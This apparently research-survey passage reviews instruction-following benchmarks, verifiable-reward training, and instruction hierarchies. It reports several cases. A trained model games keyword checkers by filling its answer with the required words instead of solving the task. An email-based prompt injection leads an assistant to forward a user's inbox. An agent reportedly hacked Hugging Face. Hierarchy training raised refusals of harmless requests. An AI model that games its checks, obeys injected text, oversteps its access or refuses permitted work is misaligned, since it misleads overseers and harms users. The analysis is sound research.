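The loose check deletes the last line of the second note and then passes the note, although the shop wanted nothing after the phrase. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that loose scoring can accept responses that break an instruction, so they report it alongside the strict score. Under the strict check, GPT-4 followed 83.6 percent of the instructions and followed every instruction on 76.9 percent of the prompts. PaLM 2 S, a much smaller Google model, scored 55.8 and 43.1 percent on the same two measures.

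A pass does not always show that the instruction had any effect. One prompt asks who built the first artificial ice rink and sets a limit of 487 words. The sample response gives a name, a place and a year in one line, and the model probably would have written the same thing without the limit.

Rule-based checks also leave out soft constraints. CoDI-Eval, published a few months later, used classifiers to check these, and two other benchmarks used models as judges. FollowBench adds constraints to a request over five levels of difficulty, so researchers can see where a model begins to fail. Its open-ended instructions need a strong judge such as GPT-4, according to *Self-play with Execution Feedback* (2024). InFoBench splits a request into yes-or-no questions and has a model answer each one. Both benchmarks show which constraint failed, as IFEval does, but their verdicts may vary with the judge.

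### IFBench and overfitting

By 2025, IFEval had become too easy to distinguish the leading models. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) reports that many models scored above 80 percent, including some with only 2 billion parameters. Developers had also begun to train on similar instructions. The technical report for Nemotron-4 340B, for example, describes synthetic training data built from IFEval's own constraint types.

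Pyatkin and colleagues wrote 58 new constraint types and combined them with unpublished requests from real chatbot conversations to make IFBench, a benchmark of 300 prompts. Some of the constraints came from users, and others test basic skills such as counting and copying. For example, a response may have to contain two statements for every question, or start each word with the next letter of the alphabet. The researchers wrote another 29 constraint types for training only.

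GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude 4 Sonnet and Qwen3-32B all scored below 50 percent on IFBench. Three smaller models show the size of the gap:

| Model | IFEval | IFBench |
|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 82.4% | 28.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 74.7% | 31.3% |
| OLMo 2 Instruct | 61.7% | 16.7% |

Pyatkin and colleagues conclude that most models overfit to IFEval's 25 types, learning those types without learning to follow constraints in general. The gap alone is weak evidence for this, because the researchers deliberately included difficult constraints. Balancing statements and questions is harder than leaving out commas, even for a model trained on neither.

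The comparison between models is more informative. Tülu 3 leads Qwen2.5 by 7.7 points on IFEval but has no lead on IFBench. Harder constraints would lower both models' scores but would not obviously erase the lead.

A training experiment gives more direct evidence. The researchers trained a model on constraints with one range of numbers and tested it on another, for example with limits of 20 to 40 sentences in training and 1 to 20 in the test. This model consistently scored lower than one trained on the test range, so it had evidently learned something about the particular numbers as well as the general skill. Training on a wider range that included the test values worked as well as training on the test range, and often better.

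### Turning the checker into a reward

InstructGPT's reward came from a model of human preferences. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the verdict of a program replaces it. Pyatkin and colleagues trained models this way in four steps:

1. They appended up to six constraints to a request, using a list of conflicts to avoid contradictory combinations.
2. The model wrote 16 responses to the same prompt.
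3. A separate function checked each constraint, and the program added up the results to get the reward.
4. The training algorithm, GRPO, compared the 16 rewards and made the better responses more likely.

If c_i(y) is 1 when response y meets constraint i and 0 otherwise, and w_i is the weight of that constraint, the reward and the comparison are

$$R(y) = \sum_{i} w_i\, c_i(y), \qquad A_j = \frac{R(y_j) - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

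where A_j determines how strongly training promotes or discourages response j. Suppose 4 of 16 lamp notes keep to the word limit and earn a reward of 1, while the rest earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each good note gets a value of about 1.73 and each bad one −0.58. If all 16 fail, their rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from that prompt. The method therefore depends on the model sometimes succeeding by chance.

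*VerIF* found that models can often follow instructions that they don't follow reliably. When it gave two models 64 attempts at each IFEval prompt, the share of prompts with at least one fully correct response was over 20 percent higher than with a single attempt.

The checking function does the same job that it did in decoding-time control. A word counter can block the end-of-sequence token during generation, grade a finished text, or supply a reward. The connection also appears when the verdict of a single checker, c(y), replaces the reward in the formula for the best model that Ziegler and colleagues' training could reach:

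$$\pi_{\text{opt}}(y \mid x) \propto \rho(y \mid x)\, e^{c(y)/\beta}$$

As before, ρ is the original model and β is the size of the penalty for drifting from it. Only the texts that pass have their probability multiplied by e^{1/β}, and then all the probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1. If β is 0.2, the factor is about 148, which would raise a model's rate of meeting a word limit from 5 percent to about 89 percent.

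As β approaches zero, only the texts that pass remain, in proportion to their probabilities under the original model. Grammar-aligned decoding aims for this same distribution. Decoding-time methods approximate it token by token each time the model generates text, while reinforcement learning adjusts the model's parameters to approximate it. The trained model then needs no checker and may follow constraints it wasn't trained on, but it isn't guaranteed to satisfy any constraint.

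Training raised the scores of all three model families that Pyatkin and colleagues tried:

| Starting model | IFEval before | IFEval after | IFBench before | IFBench after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B, before its own reinforcement learning | 81.1% | 92.2% | 25.5% | 44.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 74.7% | 89.1% | 31.3% | 45.9% |
| OLMo 2 Instruct | 61.7% | 74.5% | 16.7% | 44.6% |

Training on prompts with five or six constraints gave better results than training on prompts with up to three, even though IFEval prompts have at most three constraints and IFBench prompts have at most two.

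The researchers also used the checkers to sort responses into acceptable and unacceptable ones, then trained on the pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO). With the same prompts and starting model, reinforcement learning scored 89.7 percent on IFEval and DPO scored 79.7 percent. On IFBench, reinforcement learning scored 30.6 percent and DPO 29.3 percent. In this comparison, reinforcement learning's advantage was almost entirely on familiar types of constraint.

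The IFBench improvements may also overstate how well the skill generalizes, because the training and test lists partly overlap. Both include an instruction to place a keyword at a given position in a given sentence. One training instruction requires a single palindrome, and one test instruction requires ten.

### Checking hard and soft constraints together

A program can check only hard constraints, but many instructions also contain soft ones. *VerIF* trained on about 22,000 instructions with an average of 6.2 constraints each. About 78 percent of the constraints were soft. Code checked length, keywords and format, and QwQ-32B, an open model that reasons before it answers, judged the rest. The reward averaged the two verdicts, so a response that met all the hard constraints but missed a soft one received 0.5.

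This training raised the strict prompt-level IFEval score of an early version of Tülu 3 from 68.4 to 84.5 percent. Further runs changed or removed one part of the checker. CFBench covers a broad mix of constraints, and Multi-IF tests conversations of three turns in several languages:

| What supplied the reward | IFEval | Multi-IF, third turn | CFBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code for hard constraints, QwQ for soft | 84.5% | 54.0% | 72.0% |
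| QwQ for all constraints | 81.7% | 51.2% | 70.0% |
| QwQ for soft constraints, hard ones unchecked | 76.2% | 52.0% | 73.0% |
| Code for hard constraints, soft ones unchecked | 74.7% | 46.0% | 59.0% |

The training run that checked only hard constraints scored lowest on IFEval, even though IFEval contains only hard constraints. *VerIF* attributes this to the training data, because more than three quarters of its constraints were soft and went unchecked in that run. Checking soft constraints during training apparently helped the model follow hard ones too.

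Leaving the hard constraints unchecked lowered the IFEval score by 8.3 points, but having the judging model check them instead of code lowered it by only 2.8. That is about 15 of the 541 prompts and could be chance, so the case for code is weaker than the larger drop suggests. The quality of the judge made more difference. When the judge was Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a larger model that does not write out its reasoning first, the score fell to 76.9 percent.

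*VerIF* claims that this kind of training generalizes to unseen constraints. The trained model improved on most of IFEval's constraint groups, including some absent from its training data. Its score on the third turn of Multi-IF also rose from 40.3 to 54.0 percent, although its training used only single-turn requests in English.

Results on IFBench were less favourable, since the models trained by Pyatkin and colleagues still failed roughly half of its prompts. Both studies found some transfer, but IFBench tested it on constraints less like those used in training. IFEval's rules on letter case and punctuation resemble the format rules in VerIF's training data, whereas IFBench's rule that each word start with the next letter of the alphabet produces text that almost never occurs in ordinary writing. *VerIF* also reports results on a benchmark named IFBench, but that is an unrelated test of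 how well checkers judge responses.

### Passing the check without answering the request

A checker for keywords and length gives the same reward to a useful answer and a meaningless list, as long as both contain the required words and are long enough. The list may even earn the reward more reliably, because each sentence in a real answer could break a rule.

For example, Pyatkin and colleagues asked one of their trained models how far a flower shop should cut its prices to maximize profit. The prompt also required at least 972 words, at least six highlighted sections, the word "interview" at least five times and four other unrelated keywords. The model repeated the keywords in bold over and over and didn't solve the problem.

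The researchers also had GPT-4.1 rate how well responses answered the request with the constraints removed. It rated the responses from before the training higher for both IFEval and IFBench prompts. On AlpacaEval 2, where a judging model compares answers to general requests with those of another system, the Tülu model's score fell from 33.5 to 21.3 percent.

To counter this effect, they added a reward model trained on human preferences. If V is the checker's reward, S is the reward model's score and α is a threshold, the combined reward is

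$$F = \begin{cases} V + 1 & \text{if } V > 0 \text{ and } S > \alpha \\ V - 0.5 & \text{if } V > 0 \text{ and } S \le \alpha \\ V & \text{if } V \le 0 \end{cases}$$

With V = 1 for a pass, a good answer that obeys the constraints earns 2, a poor answer that obeys them earns 0.5, and a disobedient answer earns nothing however good it is. They set α to 7, close to the reward model's average score. The change restored most of the lost quality but also removed much of the improvement in obedience:

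| Tülu 3 8B | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 81.1% | 25.5% | 33.5% |
| Checker alone | 92.2% | 44.6% | 21.3% |
| Checker and reward model | 86.1% | 30% | 31.6% |

On IFBench, the gain shrank from about 19 points to fewer than 5. Part of the original gain may have come from the model abandoning the request, which makes an awkward constraint easier to meet. But the combined run also used fewer responses per prompt, so the rewards may not explain the whole difference.

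### Reasoning and obedience

By 2025, many models wrote out a chain of reasoning before their final answer. Two studies published that May reported that this could make them worse at following instructions. Fu, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control*, tested 23 open reasoning models on 420 prompts, each a mathematics problem with one to three checkable constraints added. The best, Qwen3-14B, met every constraint on 50.7 percent of the prompts. Larger models did not reliably do better; the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 scored 43.8 percent.

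The constraints also made the models worse at mathematics. Qwen3-14B solved 71.4 percent of the problems without constraints and 64.3 percent with them. A 1.5-billion-parameter model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning fell from 52.9 to 31.7 percent.

To test the effect of reasoning training, Fu and colleagues trained four small models on mathematics. Qwen2.5-7B changed the most:

| Training of Qwen2.5-7B | All constraints met | Average mathematics score |
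|---|---|---|
| None | 16.0% | 13.6% |
| Imitating another model's reasoning | 7.9% | 23.1% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 7.6% | 32.8% |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 10.5% | 28.4% |
| Reinforcement learning with a small extra reward for marking off the reasoning | 14.5% | 24.8% |

Qwen2.5-7B's rate of obeying instructions fell by half, from an already low level, in the two runs that used imitation. The other three models started at 10 percent or less and mostly dropped by one to three points, or a dozen prompts at most. The experiment therefore shows that training on mathematics can weaken obedience in a small model that rarely followed instructions before. It is weaker evidence about a model that developers have already trained thoroughly to follow instructions.

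Fu and colleagues suggest that long reasoning puts too much text between the constraint and the answer. Models obeyed constraints less often as their reasoning grew longer, but harder problems also lead to longer reasoning, so the researchers lengthened the reasoning artificially. They added the word "Wait" whenever a 1.5-billion-parameter model was about to stop. The model met fewer constraints the more times they did this.

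In another test, when the constraints were repeated at the end of the reasoning, Qwen3-32B met all of them on 59.3 percent of the prompts, up from 43.8 percent. The reminder added no new ability, so in at least some of the earlier failures the model had disregarded constraints it could meet. But the share of problems it solved fell from 70.0 to 63.8 percent.

Li, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Fails*, compared the same models with and without an instruction to reason step by step. They used IFEval and ComplexBench, a set of 1,150 requests in which some constraints depend on others. The IFEval figures are loose instruction-level scores:

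| Model | IFEval, direct answer | IFEval, with reasoning | ComplexBench, direct answer | ComplexBench, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 75.2% | 59.0% | 55.8% | 54.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 85.6% | 77.3% | 66.8% | 60.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86.5% | 79.5% | 67.5% | 66.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 90.6% | 90.2% | 69.8% | 67.0% |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 53.0% | 56.4% | 60.4% | 58.3% |

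Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score on IFEval barely fell, and its built-in reasoning mode, which developers had trained it to use, lowered its score by less than a point on each test. DeepSeek-R1 scored 83.3 percent on IFEval, compared with 85.2 percent for DeepSeek-V3, a related model without reasoning training. The large losses therefore came mostly from asking ordinary models to reason, and they do not show that reasoning models in general follow instructions poorly.

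Li and colleagues read the responses to find out what had changed. Reasoning helped models produce valid JSON and meet unusual requirements, such as using the letter q six times. It hurt when models focused on the content and missed a simple rule, or added a helpful explanation that broke one. Li and colleagues also measured the models' attention to the words of the constraint during generation of the answer, and found that it was lower after reasoning. This fits the explanation based on distance but does not prove that lower attention caused the failures.

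The effect of reasoning depended on what the model reasoned about. When Li and colleagues had models review and correct a draft answer, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 87.6 percent on IFEval and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 92.1 percent, both higher than when they answered directly. The smallest Llama models gained much less from the review or did worse.

The IFBench experiments are also evidence against a general conflict between reasoning and obedience. When Pyatkin and colleagues trained base models to reason before answering, with the checkers supplying the reward, the Llama and Qwen versions scored about 54 percent on IFBench. Instruction-tuned models trained without the reasoning format scored about 45 percent. The starting models also differed, so reasoning may not explain the whole advantage. But rewarding obedience, unlike rewarding correct mathematics, apparently teaches a model to use its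 reasoning to follow instructions.

Instructions about the reasoning itself are a separate problem. *ReasonIF* (2025) tested whether open reasoning models would write their reasoning in a given language, format or length. The best model complied in fewer than 25 percent of its reasoning texts, and the rate was even lower on harder problems.

### Scores and tests in 2026

IFEval is now close to its maximum. LLM Stats, a website that collects benchmark results, listed Qwen3.5-27B at 95.0 percent in June 2026.

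Models still score very differently on IFBench. On May 11, 2026, Ai2, the institute that developed it, published scores measured by the benchmarking organization Artificial Analysis. Grok 4.20 led with 82.9 percent, followed by Grok 4.3 with 81.3 percent, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview with 77.1 percent and GPT-5.5 with 75.9 percent. Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored between 54.3 and 58.6 percent. In late November 2026, the top score on Artificial Analysis' *IFBench Benchmark* page was 83.3 percent, for a version of Grok 4.3, barely higher than in May.

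Claude Opus 4.7 matched Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview on Artificial Analysis's general capability index but scored about 20 points lower on IFBench. Declan Jackson of Artificial Analysis told Ai2 that training in coding and tool use, where developers invest more, rarely also improves precise instruction following.

*Harness-IF*, published in August 2026, used constraints from practical work to test 12 models as coding agents, systems that write and change software by using tools. Claude Opus 4.7 followed 85.9 percent of the applicable rules and GPT-5.5 followed 83.1 percent. That difference is too small to rank the two, whereas IFBench had shown a large gap between them. A model's score on IFBench's unusual word puzzles is evidently a poor guide to whether it will follow a programmer's rules. *Harness-IF* also checks compliance differently from IFBench, with a judging model taking part in 86.8 percent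 of the verdicts.

Newer tests also cover longer tasks and conversations. In *ContractBench*, from May 2026, Claude Opus 4.6, the best agent tested, still violated the fixed terms of its instructions, or contract, in 22 of 99 episodes. GPT-5.1 passed 48.5 percent of the episodes, while the older GPT-5 passed 70.7 percent. *LIFT*, from October 2026, tests and trains models on constraints with a defined scope, and *ComplexIF*, from November 2026, combines many constraints with many turns.

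*Harness-IF* also addresses the weakness in IFEval's ice-rink question, where a model could obey the word limit without noticing it. The researchers observed what each model did by default and separately scored the rules that opposed this behaviour. All 12 models did worse on those rules, with Claude Opus 4.7 falling from 85.9 to 78.6 percent and GPT-5.5 from 83.1 to 77.0 percent. This suggests that ordinary satisfaction rates include some constraints the models would have met anyway.

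## 2024 to 2026: why a constraint in a prompt is treated as an alignment question

Researchers in controllable text generation usually treated a broken constraint as a shortcoming of their method, but Chen, Xu and colleagues counted obedience to explicit constraints as part of alignment. Their view makes more sense given what else people now put into prompts. A shop could tell its website's assistant to be cheerful in one sentence and forbid it from revealing customers' addresses in the next, and the model would receive both instructions in the same form.

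### The argument from stated intention

The case for treating constraints as part of alignment has four steps:

1. An aligned model serves a person's intentions, and these include what the person states.
2. Stated constraints are the part of an intention that other people can check.
3. Developers often write the limits on a deployed system as text in the prompt.
4. A model that obeys such text unreliably therefore weakens those limits.

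Step 1 is true by definition for anyone who accepts the InstructGPT researchers' account of alignment, which covers both explicit and implicit intentions. OpenAI still takes a similar view. In October 2026 it made faithfulness to human intent the foundation of its Model Spec, the public document that describes how its models should behave, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*. But someone who thinks an aligned model is one that acts well, whatever its user wants, could reject Step 1.

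Step 2 is strong for hard constraints because a program can count the words in a lamp note, but there is no record of what the shop would have wanted in a situation it never considered. It is weaker for soft constraints, where the checker may be wrong.

In many applications, the developer places a block of text called the system message before the conversation. In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) describe it as the place for a model's general instructions, safety guidelines and constraints. In one of their tests, the system message contains a secret password, protected only by an instruction not to reveal it.

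Step 4 depends on two assumptions. One is that the prompt's text is the main barrier to unwanted actions. A developer who doesn't want an assistant to forward emails can withhold the forwarding function, and then the assistant can't forward them however the prompt is worded. Wallace and colleagues also mention asking users to approve certain actions. Where the text is the only barrier, the chance of at least one breach grows with the number of actions. If an agent kept to a limit in 99 percent of its actions, and each action was independent of the others, it would complete 100 actions without a breach only about 37 percent of the time.

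The argument also assumes that a model's obedience to simple constraints is evidence about its obedience to important ones. This assumption is the weakest part of the argument, because most tests of instruction following use word counts, keywords and formats.

### Whose constraint counts

CTG researchers did not need to ask whose constraint a model should obey, because the researcher alone chose the constraint and applied it separately from the text. When researchers steered GPT-2 away from toxic language, for example, an instruction in the prefix had no authority to override them. A list of banned words would have applied even if the prefix had read "ignore the list", because the list worked outside the prompt.

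Instruction following moved the constraint into the input, and in a deployed application the input has several authors:

$$Y = \mathrm{LLM}(s, u, t)$$

Here s is the developer's system message, u is the user's message, and t is text that a tool returns, such as a web page or an email. Special tokens mark where each part begins, but nothing in the generation loop gives s priority over t. The model has to learn that priority, just as it has to learn what "cheerful" means.

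Suppose the shop's system message limits every reply to 60 words and forbids any mention of price, and a customer asks for a full price list in 300 words. Any reply will break a constraint set by the shop or the customer. A checker can't grade the reply until someone decides which constraints apply.

The question becomes more serious when part of the prompt comes from an attacker. Wallace and colleagues describe an assistant that can read, send and forward emails. The user asks it to read the latest message, which contains an order to forward the whole inbox to the sender, and the assistant obeys. They argue that this kind of attack, called prompt injection, works because models often give text from outsiders the same priority as text from developers. They compare such a model to a computer that runs every program with full access to the system.

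### Training a model to rank its instructions

Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI proposed that system messages should outrank user messages, which should outrank tool outputs. A model should follow a lower-ranking instruction if it is compatible with the higher ones. If it isn't, the model should ignore it, or refuse when it cannot otherwise proceed. A car dealer's chatbot may therefore agree to speak Spanish but not to sell a car for one dollar. Wallace and colleagues also count unrelated requests as incompatible, so the chatbot should not explain a physics equation.

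They created training examples in two ways. For compatible instructions, they had a model split a request such as "write a 20 line poem in spanish" into the task, the language and the length. They then placed the pieces at different levels of the hierarchy and trained the model to respond as if the whole request had come from the developer. Length and language are the kind of constraints that CTG had handled with special inputs and search rules.

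When instructions conflicted, they trained the model to answer as if it had never seen the lower-ranking text. They had a model write system messages with rules such as "never give legal advice", along with user messages meant to trick a chatbot into breaking them. The chatbot was then trained to give the answer it would have given without the trick. In other cases, they generated replies until a checking model found one that followed the rule. This is much like the rejection sampling that FUDGE and similar methods were designed to avoid, except that the extra replies are generated only during training.

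The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on this data and compared it with a version trained without the data. When the system message asked for a Spanish translation and the text to be translated contained an order to print a command, the ordinary version printed the command and the trained version translated the order. Resistance to attacks improved on all their main tests, with the largest gain, 63 percent, for attempts to extract the system message. It also improved by up to 34 percent on types of attack missing from the training data, including jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around a model's safety training.

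Explaining the hierarchy in the system message worked much less well than training the model on it. The explanation is part of the prompt, so a model that doesn't reliably prioritize the system message may ignore the explanation too.

On two tests built from harmless requests that resembled attacks, the trained model refused more often than the ordinary version. Wallace and colleagues also trained it to ignore every instruction it found on a website, a crude rule that they planned to refine. They expected strong attacks to still succeed. *Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) extended the hierarchy to five levels, which can conflict in ten different pairs. Its method treats violations of the highest levels as the most severe.

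### How OpenAI and Anthropic rank instructions

OpenAI's Model Spec contains a similar order, called the chain of command. As OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains, every rule in the document and every instruction has a level of authority, and models should follow the letter and spirit of the higher one when two conflict. The levels differ in what can override them:

| Kind of rule | Example | What can override it |
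|---|---|---|
| Hard rule | Do not help to make a bomb | Nothing that a developer or user writes |
| User-level default | Be objective | An explicit instruction |
| Guideline | Use a suitable tone | An explicit instruction or hints in the context |

Most of the rules are defaults that a request can override. For instance, a user can ask the model to make fun of them, despite its default against abusive language. Only an explicit request can override the defaults in the middle row. A model should not drop its objectivity because it infers that a user would like a biased answer, but the user can openly ask for one. OpenAI's reason is that an explicit request keeps the change visible.

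OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published on October 29, 2026, reorganized the document around five values: faithfulness to human intent, limiting harm, being honest and open, supporting people's ability to decide for themselves, and acting with care. The order of authority hardly changed. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) summarizes it this way: OpenAI sets the limits, developers direct their applications within those limits, and users direct the model within both. Under this order, the shop's 60-word limit would override the customer's request for 300 words.

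Conflicts can arise even when only one person gives instructions. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger thezvi discusses a user who tells the model not to let them order sweets on impulse and later asks for a lava cake. Later instructions override earlier ones of equal rank only if the user clearly means to set the earlier ones aside. The model should therefore check before ordering the cake, and go ahead if the user says to ignore the old rule. Thezvi thinks people should be able to bind themselves more firmly than this.

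Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. It lists three parties whose instructions Claude should give weight to: Anthropic, the operators who build applications on its models, and end users. Anthropic may also issue guidelines on matters such as medical advice and cybersecurity. Claude should put these guidelines ahead of general helpfulness, but they should never conflict with the constitution. Lawfare interprets the constitution's values as overriding any other instruction from Anthropic or a user.

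Thezvi describes OpenAI's document as a set of rules for action and Anthropic's as an attempt to give Claude a good character. In *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, Shany credits Anthropic with admitting that its interests generally take precedence over those of operators and users, but finds it unclear how Anthropic's guidelines rank against one another.

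Both companies accept that their models will sometimes have to break a user's stated constraint. Each such case would count as a failure in an ordinary satisfaction rate.

### Two constraints that cannot both hold

Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Control Illusion*, tested whether models give the system message priority when the two sides disagree about something simple. They wrote six pairs of incompatible constraints, all of which a program can check:

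- English or French
- All capitals or all lower case
- At least 300 words or fewer than 50
- At least ten sentences or fewer than five
- Including two keywords or avoiding them
- Using the word "like" at least five times or fewer than two

They placed one constraint in the system message and the other in the user message, together with a task such as writing a blog post about a trip to Japan. They then swapped the two constraints. With 100 tasks, six pairs of constraints and two arrangements, this made 1,200 prompts. A response could satisfy only the system message's constraint, only the user's, or neither.

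The researchers also tested each constraint alone. In a further experiment, they labelled the two constraints and added a sentence ranking one above the other. The table shows how often each model satisfied the constraint that had priority:

| Model | Constraint alone | System message against user | System message adds "You must always follow this constraint" | Labels, with ranking in the user message |
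|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 90.8% | 47.0% | 63.8% | 75.1% |
| GPT-4o mini | 85.4% | 42.7% | 49.4% | 80.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.2% | 20.3% | 32.6% | 77.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 89.9% | 14.2% | 31.7% | 79.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 86.4% | 10.1% | 11.8% | 53.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 80.3% | 6.8% | 10.8% | 52.4% |

The same models usually satisfied the same constraints when nothing conflicted with them, so inability explains little of the drop in the second column. Judging by the last column, the cause seems to be more misreading than disregard. Llama 3.1 70B could follow a ranking that the prompt spelled out, but it rarely inferred that a sentence should take priority because it was in the system message.

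The ranking worked about as well in the user message as in the system message, and in most cases better. The models evidently responded more to the ranking's content than to who had written it. This helps honest users but is a poor basis for security, since an attacker could presumably write a ranking too.

Some of the failures matched the models' default tendencies. When both constraints appeared in the user message with no ranking, all six models tended to use lower case rather than capitals, write longer texts rather than texts of fewer than five sentences, and leave the keywords out. Their responses rarely pointed out the conflict. Llama 3.1 70B had the highest rate, at 20.3 percent of responses, compared with 12 percent for GPT-4o. When GPT-4o did point out the conflict, it almost never followed the user's constraint, although about half the time it satisfied neither constraint.

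The low scores do not mean that the model followed the user in all the other cases, because some answers count as satisfying neither side. An answer in English followed by a French translation is scored this way, although some people would consider it a reasonable compromise.

*IHEval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) covers a wider range of tasks, with 3,538 examples in nine tasks. Some examples put formatting rules from IFEval in the system message and incompatible rules in the user message. In others, the system message asks for the verbs in a text while the user asks for a Spanish translation, the model has to guard a password against attackers, or a tool returns text that contains instructions.

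Each task has three versions. The reference version puts everything in one user message, the aligned version spreads compatible instructions over several levels, and the conflict version adds an incompatible instruction at a lower level. This design separates the effect of the conflict from the effect of dividing up the prompt. GPT-4o averaged 91.9 percent in the reference version, 91.0 in the aligned version and 70.0 in the conflict version. Llama 3.1 70B averaged 92.3, 78.8 and 14.0 percent, so dividing up the prompt alone lowered its score by 13.5 points.

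GPT-4o had the highest average score when instructions conflicted in IHEval, and GPT-4o mini had the highest in *Control Illusion*. Both papers link these results to OpenAI's training on the instruction hierarchy. This is plausible, but the GPT-4o models differ from the others in many other ways. All the models in both studies date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores are weak evidence about current systems.

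In IHEval, Zhang and colleagues also score a model lower if it asks which instruction to follow, because asking treats both as equally important. According to thezvi, the October 2026 Model Spec says models should seek clarification when they need it. A model that asks too readily would lose points on IHEval.

### Is a miscount misalignment?

One objection to the whole argument is that "misalignment" exaggerates what went wrong when a model writes 66 words instead of 60, because the model made a mistake and wasn't pursuing some other aim.

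This is right about inability, which is one of the three causes of a broken constraint, along with misreading and disregard. Inability is a matter of competence, and training a model to count better would fix it. But when a model could have kept to a limit and disregards it because its training rewarded longer answers, it was trained toward something other than what the user asked for. That counts as misalignment in the InstructGPT researchers' sense, even if the model has no secret goal. Misreading falls in between, since a model that mistakes a customer for the developer may be trying to obey.

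Earlier versions of the Model Spec drew a similar line, listing misaligned goals and execution errors as separate sources of risk. According to thezvi, the October 2026 version combines them under failures that originate with the model, and he would have kept them separate. The shop may not care about the difference, because a 75-word note is too long for its label whatever the cause. But a developer needs to know the cause to choose a fix, because practice at counting won't help a model that already counts well enough, and a different reward won't help one that can't count.

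### Harmful constraints and literal obedience

A second objection is that a model can obey constraints and still behave badly. A model that obeyed every stated constraint would also obey a request to be as offensive as possible, so a perfect satisfaction rate would be a bad sign. The same obedience made InstructGPT easier to misuse.

Under OpenAI's chain of command, a refusal can count as obedience to a higher rule. A model that won't help build a bomb is following OpenAI's hard rules over the user's request. This keeps obedience linked to alignment, but a test must now measure more than whether the model met the user's constraint, because the right result depends on every instruction that ranks above it.

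The answer also leaves the moral question to whoever writes the highest-level rules. OpenAI accepts that people will sometimes disagree with the result. It does not want its models to try to benefit humanity on their own initiative, because training them to choose which instructions to obey on that basis would make the company a judge of morality on a very broad scale. Its critics can reply that writing the hard rules already gives it some of that power. Therefore, even when a stated constraint is good evidence of what someone wants, it may not be evidence that a model should provide it.

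Literal compliance can also defeat the purpose of a request. The IFBench researchers' model filled an answer about flower prices with the required keywords, and the answer followed much of the prompt but was useless. The October 2026 Model Spec warns against following instructions only literally, but also against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". If a user asks it to send an angry email, for instance, the model may point out that the user could regret it, but it should not treat its own prediction as the user's decision.

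Infobae gives a milder example of the same policy. A model that helps someone compare job offers may use a preference they mentioned earlier, such as predictable hours, as long as it states the assumption and lets them correct it.

This objection weakens step 2 of the argument, because a checker tests only the literal wording of an instruction. But the wording still matters. The shop may have asked for at most 60 words because the label has no room for more. A model that writes 75 words because they present the lamp better is guessing at the purpose of the limit, and an observer can't distinguish this from ignoring the limit. So a model that thinks a stated limit is mistaken should usually either follow it and mention the doubt, or ask.

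### From word limits to limits on action

The hardest objection to answer is that how well a model follows word limits may not predict how well it follows limits on its actions, such as a rule against sending emails. *Control Illusion* can't settle this because it uses only constraints that a program can check. Geng and colleagues note that safety guidelines and rules for agents might show different patterns.

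IHEval allows a rough comparison, because it tests the same models on formatting rules and on tasks closer to security. These are scores from the conflict versions of three of its tasks:

| Model | Formatting rules in a single exchange | Refusing access to attackers | Doing the task despite an instruction injected into a tool's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 49.5% | 91.2% | 62.5% |
| Qwen-2 72B | 35.8% | 36.8% | 46.0% |
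| GPT-4o mini | 33.9% | 70.3% | 0% |
| Mistral Large | 25.2% | 23.9% | 13.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 14.3% | 24.4% | 14.0% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 10.8% | 46.6% | 39.0% |

GPT-4o did best on all three tasks, which suggests some shared skill. Among the other five models, formatting scores did not predict performance on the other two tasks well. Qwen-2 and GPT-4o mini were two points apart on formatting, but GPT-4o mini was far better at refusing access and failed every time with injected instructions. Claude 3 Sonnet had the lowest formatting score but the third-best score on both of the other tasks. Six models are too few to measure the relationship well, and the tasks only simulate tools, so they don't show how an agent behaves when its actions have real effects. Newer results for coding agents show a similar mismatch. Claude Opus 4.7 was well behind GPT-5.5 on IFBench but level with it on programmers'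 rules.

There are also reasons to expect a difference between constraints on text and limits on action. Writing exactly 60 words takes skill, but an agent can obey a rule against sending emails by simply not sending any. An agent that breaks such a rule is therefore less likely to have been unable to follow it, unless it failed to recognize that the rule covered its action. Limits on action also tend to get in the way of an agent's task, which a ban on commas rarely does. And an agent can get around them indirectly, for example by having another program send the email. The October 2026 Model Spec specifically forbids getting around a restriction through delegation or indirect action.

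The consequences differ too, because the shop can shorten a note before printing it but can't recall an email. In its guidance on side effects, OpenAI asks models to favour reversible steps and keep their actions in proportion to the goal, neither of which a word counter measures.

In 2026, CNA reports, OpenAI disclosed that during testing an autonomous AI agent had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. As with the overlong lamp note, the system pursued a result and violated a limit on how to achieve it. But an agent able to break into another company's systems was also able to leave them alone, so inability is not a plausible explanation.

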